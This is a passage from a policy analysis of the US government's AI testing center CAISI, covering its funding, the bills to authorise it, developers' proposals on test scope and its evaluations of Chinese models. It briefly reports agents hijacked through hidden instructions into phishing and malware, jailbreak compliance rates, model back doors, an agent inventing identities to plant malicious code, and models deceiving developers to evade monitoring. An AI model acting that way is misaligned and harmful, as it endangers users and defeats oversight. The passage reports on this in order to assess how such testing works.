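Some developers asked for funding before they asked for legislation. In a letter on April 23, 2024, more than 80 organisations urged the congressional spending committees to meet NIST's request for $48 million for its AI work in fiscal year 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped to organise the letter. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list of signatories. NIST set the $48 million figure, which covered research and standards as well as the institute, so we can't infer from it how much the signatories thought the institute itself needed.

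Two bills would have written the institute into law. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI endorsed in the summer of 2024. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the House Science Committee approved on September 11. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the endorsers.

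The Senate bill still had to specify which agency's director would establish the institute. Its text referred only to "the Director", as the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) pointed out. The two chambers also had to agree on a single version before the end of the year, when unfinished bills would lapse.

ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the October 21 letter to the leaders of both parties. Its signatories asked Congress to "codify and provide the resources" for a US institute focused on research and on testing models before deployment. They warned that other countries might otherwise "write the rules for this powerful technology". They did not say how much funding the institute should receive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the letter, but xAI did not.

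| Developer | April 2024 letter on NIST's budget | October 2024 letter on a statute | Listed endorser of the 2024 House bill | Listed endorser of a 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |

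Meta signed even though, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had no testing agreement with the institute. Signing committed it to little, however, since neither the letter nor a law establishing the institute would have required it to hand over a model.

The bills failed despite this support. Their sponsors hoped to attach them to legislation that Congress had to pass, especially the annual defence bill. According to Axios (2024), a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, prevented that. Cruz saw the Senate bill as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee, he had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him.

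Cruz and the other objectors did not need a majority, because time was short and the sponsors needed near-unanimous consent to add anything to the defence bill. Republicans had just won the election, so they had less reason to compromise. Young, a Republican like Cruz, said nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy and that he would be "happy to call it something else". Congress passed the defence bill on December 18. Its AI provisions mainly concerned the military's own use of AI, and Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) described them as the first and probably the last of that Congress.

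### Anthropic's request for a permanent center

The institute therefore entered 2025 without a law authorizing it, and narrowly escaped deep job cuts that spring. Anthropic raised the matter again in September 2025, in written answers to a House committee's questions after a hearing on competition with China. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) asked Congress to "permanently authorize" CAISI so that the government could better test frontier models for dangers to national security.

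Haley Stevens, a Democratic member from Michigan, asked which investments mattered most. Clark named a team that combined national security knowledge with technical expertise in AI, and better access to classified computing, both in the cloud and on government premises. He said that Anthropic could test for some dangers itself but that its expertise in national security was "limited relative to the federal government". He did not give a funding figure.

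Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026, with CAISI in place of the old institute. The supporters quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* are trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none is a frontier developer. One of them, the Software & Information Industry Association, complained that the UK institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The bill again faces an obstacle in Cruz, who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) noted.

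### What the House bill would do

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act in the House on June 18, 2026. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that the committee took up and then amended, would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and three months to appoint a director. The initials would remain CAISI. The drafters may have changed the name late, because the bill's entry for the table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security". The bill does not mention the existing center, its staff or its agreements with developers. The Secretary would presumably convert the existing center into the new one, but the bill does not require it.

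Most of the duties would be familiar to CAISI's staff:

- evaluating models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, under voluntary agreements with developers
- improving defences against jailbreaks, tampering and the theft of models
- assessing American models and those of foreign adversaries
- helping NIST write voluntary standards, and checking whether companies follow them

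The center would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It would have 180 days to decide, after consulting other agencies, which AI systems the law covers. The director would gain the right to join interagency discussions of AI policy at the White House and to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. That might help a small office whose warnings would otherwise have to go through NIST and the Commerce Department.

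The center also could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the related activity. This protection would make developers more likely to show testers a dangerous flaw, because they would not expect the evidence to be used against them in an enforcement case. But a regulator who learned of a danger through a voluntary test might be unable to act on what the developer had supplied.

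The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Tests before release usually depend on confidential material from the developer, so a company could probably keep much of an unfavourable report from the public.

According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members adopted amendments before the vote to add work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking of how far AI can conduct AI research by itself.

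### The money and the limit on experts

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress appropriated for 2026. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". Babin promised to work on the number later.

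The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had already estimated that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year for the Action Plan tasks related to "AI readiness". It put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. That budget may be higher than the $10 million appropriation because it includes money from elsewhere, but both are far below what IFP estimated CAISI needed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

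Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have lifted a limit of 15 "critical technical experts". The limit applies only to scientists, engineers and other professionals whom the center could recruit outside normal civil service rules and pay up to the vice president's salary. The Secretary could hire as many ordinary employees as the budget allowed, but these experts would be the hardest people to recruit under the normal rules and pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimated that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the limit on most federal pay, and senior researchers at least five times as much.

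The bill also falls short of the permanent basis that Anthropic requested, because the section that creates the center would expire five years after enactment. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the center's legal basis would end in December 2031, early in the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. Congress often uses expiry dates to force itself to review a programme, but if it did not renew this law, CAISI would return to the position it is in today.

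### Endorsements and progress by December 2026

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists only two endorsers, the nonprofit SeedAI and the trade association ITI. None of the three frontier developers that endorsed Obernolte's similar bill in 2024 is on the list.

This probably doesn't mean developers had turned against the idea. The committee voted only a week after Obernolte introduced the bill, which left little time to collect endorsements, and ITI, which endorsed it, represents large technology companies. In early June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had also called for strengthening CAISI as the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". Still, ITI's endorsement doesn't show what each of its members thinks, and xAI doesn't appear on any list of supporters from 2024 or 2026.

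Obernolte's bill had not become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor, and there is no public report of a floor vote on Obernolte's bill since. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

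Obernolte had also included the center in a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which he drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The June draft would have written CAISI into law and preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required large developers to hire private auditors and given CAISI the new job of certifying those auditors and receiving their reports, as Cybersecurity Dive explained.

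This package resembles the trade OpenAI proposed in March 2025, of federal oversight for relief from state laws, but it would have placed real duties on developers. On July 23 the sponsors later introduced its audit and transparency rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described as drawn from the wider draft. There is no public report of a vote on the original package. Separating CAISI's statute from preemption makes the statute less controversial, but it also gives companies that mainly want preemption less reason to push for the statute.

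### What a given budget could buy

This table gives a simple calculation of how much difference it would make to fund CAISI at $10 million, $20 million or $100 million. Every figure in it is an assumption, because CAISI has not published its staffing or its costs per test.

| Item | Assumed value | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 people | A small office; half test American models and half do everything else |
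| Cost per employee | $200,000 a year, with overheads | The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center, spends about $186,000 per employee |
| Labour for one evaluation | 8 people for 6 weeks | Equal to one person's working year of 48 weeks |
| Computing and outside experts for one evaluation | $150,000 | A guess |
| Releases to test | 24 a year | Six developers with four important releases each |

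On these assumptions, one evaluation costs $350,000. The 15 testers can complete 15 evaluations a year, leaving nine of the 24 releases untested. The office spends $8.25 million, of which $6 million goes to salaries and overheads and $2.25 million to other testing costs. Testing all 24 releases would take 39 employees and cost $11.4 million, so $10 million would not be enough.

A budget of $20 million therefore looks comfortable only if six weeks is enough for each evaluation. The UK institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted months. If each evaluation took 18 weeks and the other testing costs also tripled, covering all 24 releases would require 87 employees and $28.2 million a year. That figure includes nothing for building classified computing facilities, and the 15 employees who do everything else would have to cover foreign models, standards and the bill's other duties.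 Salaries closer to those at AI companies would raise the total further.

Even with enough money for the year, the office could run short of testers when several models launch at once. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on September 22, 2026. Testing all three at once would occupy 24 testers under these assumptions, and the office has 15. It would have to shorten the tests, skip a model or ask a company to wait.

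The example probably assumes fewer and deeper tests than the center runs. CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, less than two years after its first agreements, which is faster than the example's 15 a year. Either many of those evaluations were smaller than the example assumes, or the center had more people. With a small budget, the center can still say that it tested a model. More money mainly pays for longer tests, which can catch flaws that a short test would miss, as happened with ChatGPT Agent.

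### Whether developers wanted a weak tester

When developers lobbied in 2026, CAISI already had official status, no power over them and $10 million a year. They would have had little reason to lobby if they wanted the prestige of a government test from an office with too little money to find much.

ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and support for the center. Anthropic's 2026 statement of priorities, *Policy*, also calls for "well-funded teams" inside NIST and "sustained investment in evaluators". These requests are some evidence that neither company wanted an incompetent tester.

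But of the developers' requests to Congress in 2024 and 2025 described above, only the April 2024 letter included a figure, and NIST had chosen it. The estimates of $84 million and $100 million came from a think tank and a congressman, respectively. A call for a "well-funded" or "strengthened" center could mean a budget of $20 million or $100 million. A developer that wanted the larger sum could have publicly backed Obernolte's amendment, but none is on record as doing so. The amendment was short-lived, though, and companies may have supported it in private.

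The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes how, in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive asked lawmakers to spend more on testing but not to require government approval before a release. OpenAI therefore wanted a capable tester that could not stop a launch. The developers' proposals differ on the separate question of whether testing itself should be compulsory.

### Whether any developer offered to pay

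All these requests were for public money. There is no public sign that any developer has proposed to pay for CAISI itself, through a fee for each test or a levy on the industry. American drug companies already pay fees toward the government's review of their products. AI developers could easily afford to contribute. Anthropic says it is investing $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and $100 million is 0.2% of that.

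Anthropic has come closest, by promising government testers staff and computing power after the suspension of Fable 5. This help could cover one of the larger costs in the example above. But the company being tested provides it and can withdraw it, and it doesn't help the government test models from a less generous competitor.

IFP and the Federation of American Scientists have discussed another way to bring in private money, a NIST Foundation. Congress would set it up as a nonprofit to collect donations and pay for fellowships and other support for NIST's work. The Federation doubted that it could provide technical capacity on the scale the Commerce Department needs. Donations from AI companies would also raise a question about the center's independence, since it would be testing its donors' products. A compulsory levy would reduce that problem, because Congress would set the amount and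 no company could threaten to stop paying after a bad test result.

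## The case for limiting government tests to national-security risks

CAISI is too small to test for everything that might go wrong with an AI model, so someone has to choose which risks it tests for. In 2025 the developers that advised the US government mostly wanted it to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proposed a longer list of risks, which still left out everyday harms such as fraud and discrimination.

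### Narrow and wide scopes

Under the narrow scope, testers check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Many proposals add radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes the list "cyber and CBRN". In each case, a person intends the harm and the model makes it easier.

A wider scope also covers two dangers that do not depend on a malicious user. The first is loss of control. In a small example from the UK institute's tests of Mythos 5, an agent invented identities to get malicious code into a real software project. The second is AI that speeds up AI research, which OpenAI calls "recursive self-improvement". If models do much of the work of building their successors, new models may arrive faster than anyone can test them.

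A government could also test for bias, fraud, breaches of privacy or harm to children. A single case is rarely a catastrophe, but these harms are already happening.

### What each developer proposed

In their March 2025 submissions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI named cyber and weapons risks, but none listed loss of control as something to test. Anthropic came closest, suggesting that the Energy Department or the Director of National Intelligence study how to keep "sufficient control" over highly autonomous models.

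The proposals of summer 2026 were much more detailed. OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2, and Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework on June 10. Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) the same month. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a separate proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14.

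| Developer | Date | Cyber | Weapons | Loss of control | AI-driven research | Other risks or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Yes | Biological | Not named | Not named | |
| Google | March 2025 | Yes | CBRN | Not named | Not named | |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes | CBRN | Not named | Not named | Back doors and "malign influence" in foreign models |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | Not itemised | Not named | Not named | "Large-scale public safety risks"; in the UK, chatbots in sensitive contexts |
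| OpenAI | June 2026 | Yes | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Misalignment |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Yes | Biological | Yes | Yes | |
| Google | June 2026 | Yes | CBRN | Not named | Not named | |
| Hassabis | July 2026 | Yes | Biological, and "other high-risk domains" | In part: deception and evading safeguards | Not named | Watermarks on AI images; readable reasoning |

Not all of the 2026 lists describe work for CAISI. Under Anthropic's framework, developers and private evaluators would test first, and a government agency might later supplement or replace the evaluators. Google and Hassabis would have a new body, funded largely by industry, set standards. But each list shows which dangers the developer thought serious enough for outside scrutiny.

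Anthropic listed the fewest weapons. It chose risks where the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term". It did not explain why it left out chemical and nuclear weapons, but it may have thought that models would help less with those than with biological weapons.

Meta took part in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), which concerned "national security and public safety risks" in general. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was working on his own memo. In May 2026, xAI signed CAISI's agreement on national security testing, but its acceptance doesn't show what it would have asked for.

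### Knowledge that only the government has

Governments' classified knowledge made an agreement worth having in 2024, and it is also a reason to limit what they test. Universities, journalists and charities can examine a released model for bias, but they have no more access to weapons secrets than developers do. Microsoft argued in May 2026 that companies cannot test for national security dangers without governments, because the institutes and the agencies behind them have expertise that nobody else has. A small institute that spends its budget on work others could do may not get to the work that only it can do.

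However, Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on OpenAI's blueprint, that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements agencies need to use secret knowledge do not yet exist in usable form. Khan thought that setting them up might be harder than gathering the intelligence.

More fundamentally, the argument that governments have secret expertise does not support testing for the risks added in 2026, which are that a model might escape its developers' control or help build its successor. There is little reason to think that intelligence agencies know more about these risks than developers do, and the people who understand them best mostly work at the companies. A government may still have other good reasons to test for them, such as its independence.

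### Severity and measurement

Tests before release are most valuable where the damage cannot be repaired afterwards. A court can compensate someone denied a loan by a biased system, but it cannot reverse a pandemic. Google's 2026 proposal relies on this difference. Google wanted new standards for frontier models. For everyday products such as chatbots, it preferred to apply existing laws, since "if something is illegal to do without AI, it's illegal to do with AI", and to amend them where necessary.

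This is a strong argument for testing weapons and cyber risks first, but a weaker one for testing nothing else, because existing law often works only after somebody has proved harm. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a model ranked the applications, let alone why. Without a public tester, the evidence has to come from the company, a lawsuit or researchers who happen to look.

Supporters of a narrow scope can also argue that the risks it covers are measurable. In a hacking test, the model either breaks into the simulated network or fails. But bias, which falls outside that scope, can be easy to measure too. A tester can give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement are much harder to measure, and Khan describes them as "precisely the ones with no accepted measurement". Khan finds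 no agreed methods even for cyber and CBRN, and the inconsistent scores in the 2024 joint tests support that view.

If governments chose tests by how easily a risk can be measured, they would test for job discrimination before loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed the opposite, so their case has to depend on how severe the harm would be.

CAISI's official duties require it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This could cause trouble, because if the center may study a danger only after somebody has demonstrated it, it cannot help develop the first tests. OpenAI's blueprint would avoid this problem by having CAISI treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority and work with developers, academics and security agencies on ways to measure it. Developers would share their own measurements, and independent assessors would check them periodically.

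Khan objects that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone if nobody can yet define that thing. That is a good reason to delay the legal duty, but not to delay the research. Congress may settle part of the question if it passes the House bill on CAISI with the amendment on tracking AI-driven research.

### Protection from politics

A narrow scope might also help an institute survive a change of government. Democrats and Republicans both fear a biological attack, but they disagree about what a biased chatbot is and whether officials should act on it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, came close to this argument in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026). He described CAISI as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump" and said it could provide "durable" federal capacity. Events in 2025 partly support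 this idea. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, and British ministers steered their institute away from bias and free speech but kept it open.

Limiting tests to a short list of risks may help keep an institute open, but it does not make the institute independent. None of the tests the US institute published in 2024 concerned political opinions, yet a few months later it came close to losing much of its staff. Lutnick still complained of censorship when he renamed the institute, and in 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations.

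Tests of speech raise a related worry, because there is no agreed standard for whether a model treats a politician fairly. If officials graded such answers, whoever was in power could pressure those officials, and companies would have a reason to adjust their models to please the government. Anthropic's framework includes a safeguard against a similar abuse. It would bar the agency from favouring or penalising a developer "on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record" or to its capabilities in the four risk areas, so an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could not use the safety rules to punish its maker.

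This is a convincing reason to keep officials from grading political opinions, but a poor one for leaving fraud or hiring discrimination out of the tests, since these are often illegal whoever is in power. Developers have also applied the principle inconsistently. In 2025 OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for "malign influence", which requires judging speech. In the same submission it complained that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were more willing to explain identity fraud, but it did not suggest that the government test American models for that.

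### One federal test, and the harms left over

Developers also want to avoid repeating the same test. Google complained in 2025 that foreign governments might require "duplicative pre-deployment testing to gain market access". In its 2026 paper, it hoped that other countries would automatically accept models the new American body had verified. Lehane made a similar argument about US states, warning that they should not be "in effect making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country".

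Repeated tests take time, and they can also be dangerous because a version of a model without safeguards could leak from any additional tester that receives it. Anthropic wanted anyone with such access to have security proportionate to the damage a leak could do.

All this supports having a single tester for each risk, but it does not show that the tests should cover only a few risks, since one federal office could test for fraud as well as hacking.

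A short list of risks for federal testing can even help with harms outside the list, if federal law overrides state laws only on the listed risks. OpenAI's blueprint would override only state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" and leave states free to act on matters such as protecting young people. Khan expects years of lawsuits over that boundary, and notes that OpenAI left privacy, discrimination and fraud to other rules that it did not describe. Anthropic's framework went further to protect the states. Judges would resolve doubts in favour of state authority outside the specific functions that Congress had taken over, and complying with the federal rules would give a company no immunity under other state laws.

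Google gave the fullest account of how to handle harms outside national security. It wanted federal law to require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban game-like rewards for minors and set procedures for questions about self-harm. It also wanted generative AI services to be required to watermark their output. Someone would still have to check whether products complied.

The UK institute is a small example of a public body studying a social harm without giving up its security work. Its agreement with Microsoft covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and also research on how conversational AI interacts with users "in sensitive contexts". However, the UK institute has far more money than CAISI.

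### "Defensible" and "convenient"

Khan calls OpenAI's narrow definition of safety the blueprint's "single most consequential framing choice". Khan finds it defensible because the listed risks are the ones that could lead to catastrophe, and convenient because it "routes the burden to government and away from frontier model producers". Rules on privacy, discrimination and consumer harm impose continuing costs on any company that sells to the public, while tests for weapons risks happen at a few major launches and officials do much of the work.

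The companies could still be right about which dangers are worst, even though the limit is convenient for them. The criticism also fits the 2025 lists better than the 2026 ones. OpenAI would let outside assessors examine powerful models that a company uses only internally, and how the company monitors them, to track progress toward recursive self-improvement. A company that cared only about convenience would have kept to cyber and CBRN, because examining internal models would expose research that competitors would very much like to see.

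Khan replies that nobody has a standard measure of self-improvement, and that whoever writes one "defines what counts as dangerous". Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would write it in collaboration with developers, partly using figures they supplied. The companies could end up with a lenient standard that carried the government's authority. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. The concern is fair, because OpenAI's plan gives CAISI formal authorship but does not include the other safeguards.

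### Loss of control and AI research join the list

OpenAI and Anthropic both added loss of control and AI-driven research between March 2025 and June 2026, but they described the second differently. OpenAI was concerned with AI speeding up AI development. It said it already saw "early signs" of this and called it potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". Anthropic's category was automated research "in key domains" that could make the other three risks worse. This could include a model that speeds up dangerous biological research as well as one that helps train a better model.

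Anthropic also gave loss of control a more concrete meaning. Developers would have to report within 15 days any case in which a model that was out of control killed or injured someone. They would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These definitions cover incidents rather than how to predict them, but testers can use them to identify behaviour to look for.

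Both dangers had come up in government testing before. The White House commitments of 2023 included tests of whether a model could copy itself. Both joint tests of 2024 measured how well a model could improve another machine-learning model, which is a small part of AI research. The developers asked the government to return to these subjects and give them much more weight.

### Whether the developers wanted more than the government did

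Anthropic wanted the government to test for more risks than the White House did. Under the June 2 order, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, agencies decide which models count as frontier models by assessing their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. In the essay he published with Anthropic's framework, Amodei called early policy actions "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the order to require tests for all four risks Anthropic had identified.

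But the order is only one part of federal policy. CAISI's duties already included biological and chemical risks, so Google's list was barely wider than the center's existing scope, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were clearly wider. The House committee's amendment on AI research came three weeks after OpenAI's blueprint and brought Congress closer to both companies' positions, but it has not become law.

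It is less clear how hard OpenAI pressed for the wider scope. In July Lehane described the administration's planned framework as a way to test the most capable models "on cyber". He welcomed its timetable and asked for a consistent, repeatable process. He referred readers to the blueprint but did not mention loss of control or self-improvement. OpenAI may have regarded a cyber framework as a sensible first step, or it may have cared more about predictable launches that summer, when it had just restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

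Google's position varies between documents. The company's June paper confined its benchmarks for frontier models to cyber and CBRN. A month later, Hassabis proposed testing AI agents for deception and for attempts to get around their safeguards, and wrote that society would need to keep control of "recursively self-improving systems". Axios found the prescriptions of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei "remarkably similar". On the scope of testing, Hassabis was closer to Altman and Amodei than to Google's paper.

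## Requests that government institutes test Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it for free. OpenAI rated its reasoning "at best on par with several US models". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more concerned about R1's willingness to answer dangerous questions. Schneider (2025) interviewed him about it on February 5 in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Anthropic had tested whether models would supply information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei said R1 "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" (quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*).

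### Testing, publishing and restricting

In their March 2025 submissions to the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the government to test Chinese models. Only OpenAI proposed restricting the models' use, and neither company asked the government to publish the test results.

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic". It gave R1 as its example, reporting that the model had answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It conceded that R1 was not yet capable enough to matter for national security. The restrictions it requested were on American exports of chips and certain model weights.

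OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for malign influence and for back doors, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and argued that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over user data.

OpenAI suggested the restriction in a different part of its submission, on export controls. It said security rules for data centres in friendly countries could include a ban on Chinese equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that OpenAI might have meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. The wording also leaves open whether every Chinese model would count as a risk. A rule for data centres would still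 be narrower than the general ban some headlines described.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

### Anthropic's evidence to the House

On June 25, Jack Clark gave a House committee on competition with China a much fuller account of Anthropic's tests (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). The tests covered the original R1 and R1-0528, an updated version DeepSeek had released in May.

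| Anthropic's test | R1 | R1-0528 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, points out of 100 | About 17 | About 22 | About 50 (Sonnet 3.7); over 80 (Sonnet 4) |
| Speeding up the training of another AI model, median gain | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet of October 2024); 200% (Opus 4) |
| Refusals on 24 expert questions about biological weapons | Not given | 4 | 13 and 12 (Claude 4 models) |

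By these results, DeepSeek's models were less capable than Claude but more willing to help. Clark estimated that both DeepSeek models were about six months behind the American frontier when they were released. The R1 models beat Anthropic's newest models only on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, where both companies' models also beat human experts.

The refusal figures were presented in the political debate as stronger evidence than they are. They come from 24 questions, and the Claude 4 models refused only about half of them. But Representative Haley Stevens wrote in a follow-up question that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. Clark repeated the figures in his written answers of September 2025 without correcting her, though he did tell her that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

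Clark asked Congress to strengthen CAISI's ability to test all frontier models, "particularly those from foreign developers located in authoritarian countries". He wanted the government to keep its test questions secret, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. The updated R1 had looked close to the frontier on some public tests but not on Anthropic's private ones. Stevens also asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licences for open models that raised security risks. Clark answered that the government should be able to test every kind of frontier model, and did not address licences.

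### Testing a model without its developer

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI describes downloading the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and running it on cloud servers it controlled. Z.ai could not see the test questions, change the model during testing or end CAISI's access.

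The lack of cooperation also makes testing harder. Testers get the model when everyone else does and have to find the best settings without the developer's help. A poor setup can make a foreign model look worse than it is. On mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to make sure it was running the model properly.

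Testing a Chinese model is also less likely to lead its developer to fix flaws. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but none of CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models records a fix.

Clark wanted tests "before widespread deployment", which is difficult if a model is published and deployed on the same day. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was a partial exception. Moonshot launched it as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, when the public could already use the model but not yet download it. Testing at this earlier stage meant a narrower assessment, because the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to selected cyber evaluations.

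### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. NIST reported that the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". iHLS, a security news site, put the gap at up to 80%. Both figures are consistent with the scores CAISI republished that December. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%, so GPT-5 solved 84% more. On a test of repairing real software, Opus 4 solved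 66.7% and V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more. The American and DeepSeek models were close in science and general knowledge.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

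CAISI also tested political content and found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. Anthropic had found a similar slant when it tested R1-0528 as an online content moderator. The model also gave harsher ratings to criticism of human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and the US.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation supports a narrower warning about DeepSeek's models of that year, especially for companies building agents. It did not test foreign AI in general.

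### Later evaluations

CAISI's subsequent reports covered different subjects, so they are hard to read as one series.

| Date of report | Model | What CAISI tested | Capability finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model at its release, but below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
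| July 8, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber only, with the UK institute | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading American models |

Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but with only 7% when it asked in English. None of the three reports from 2026 includes results on political content.

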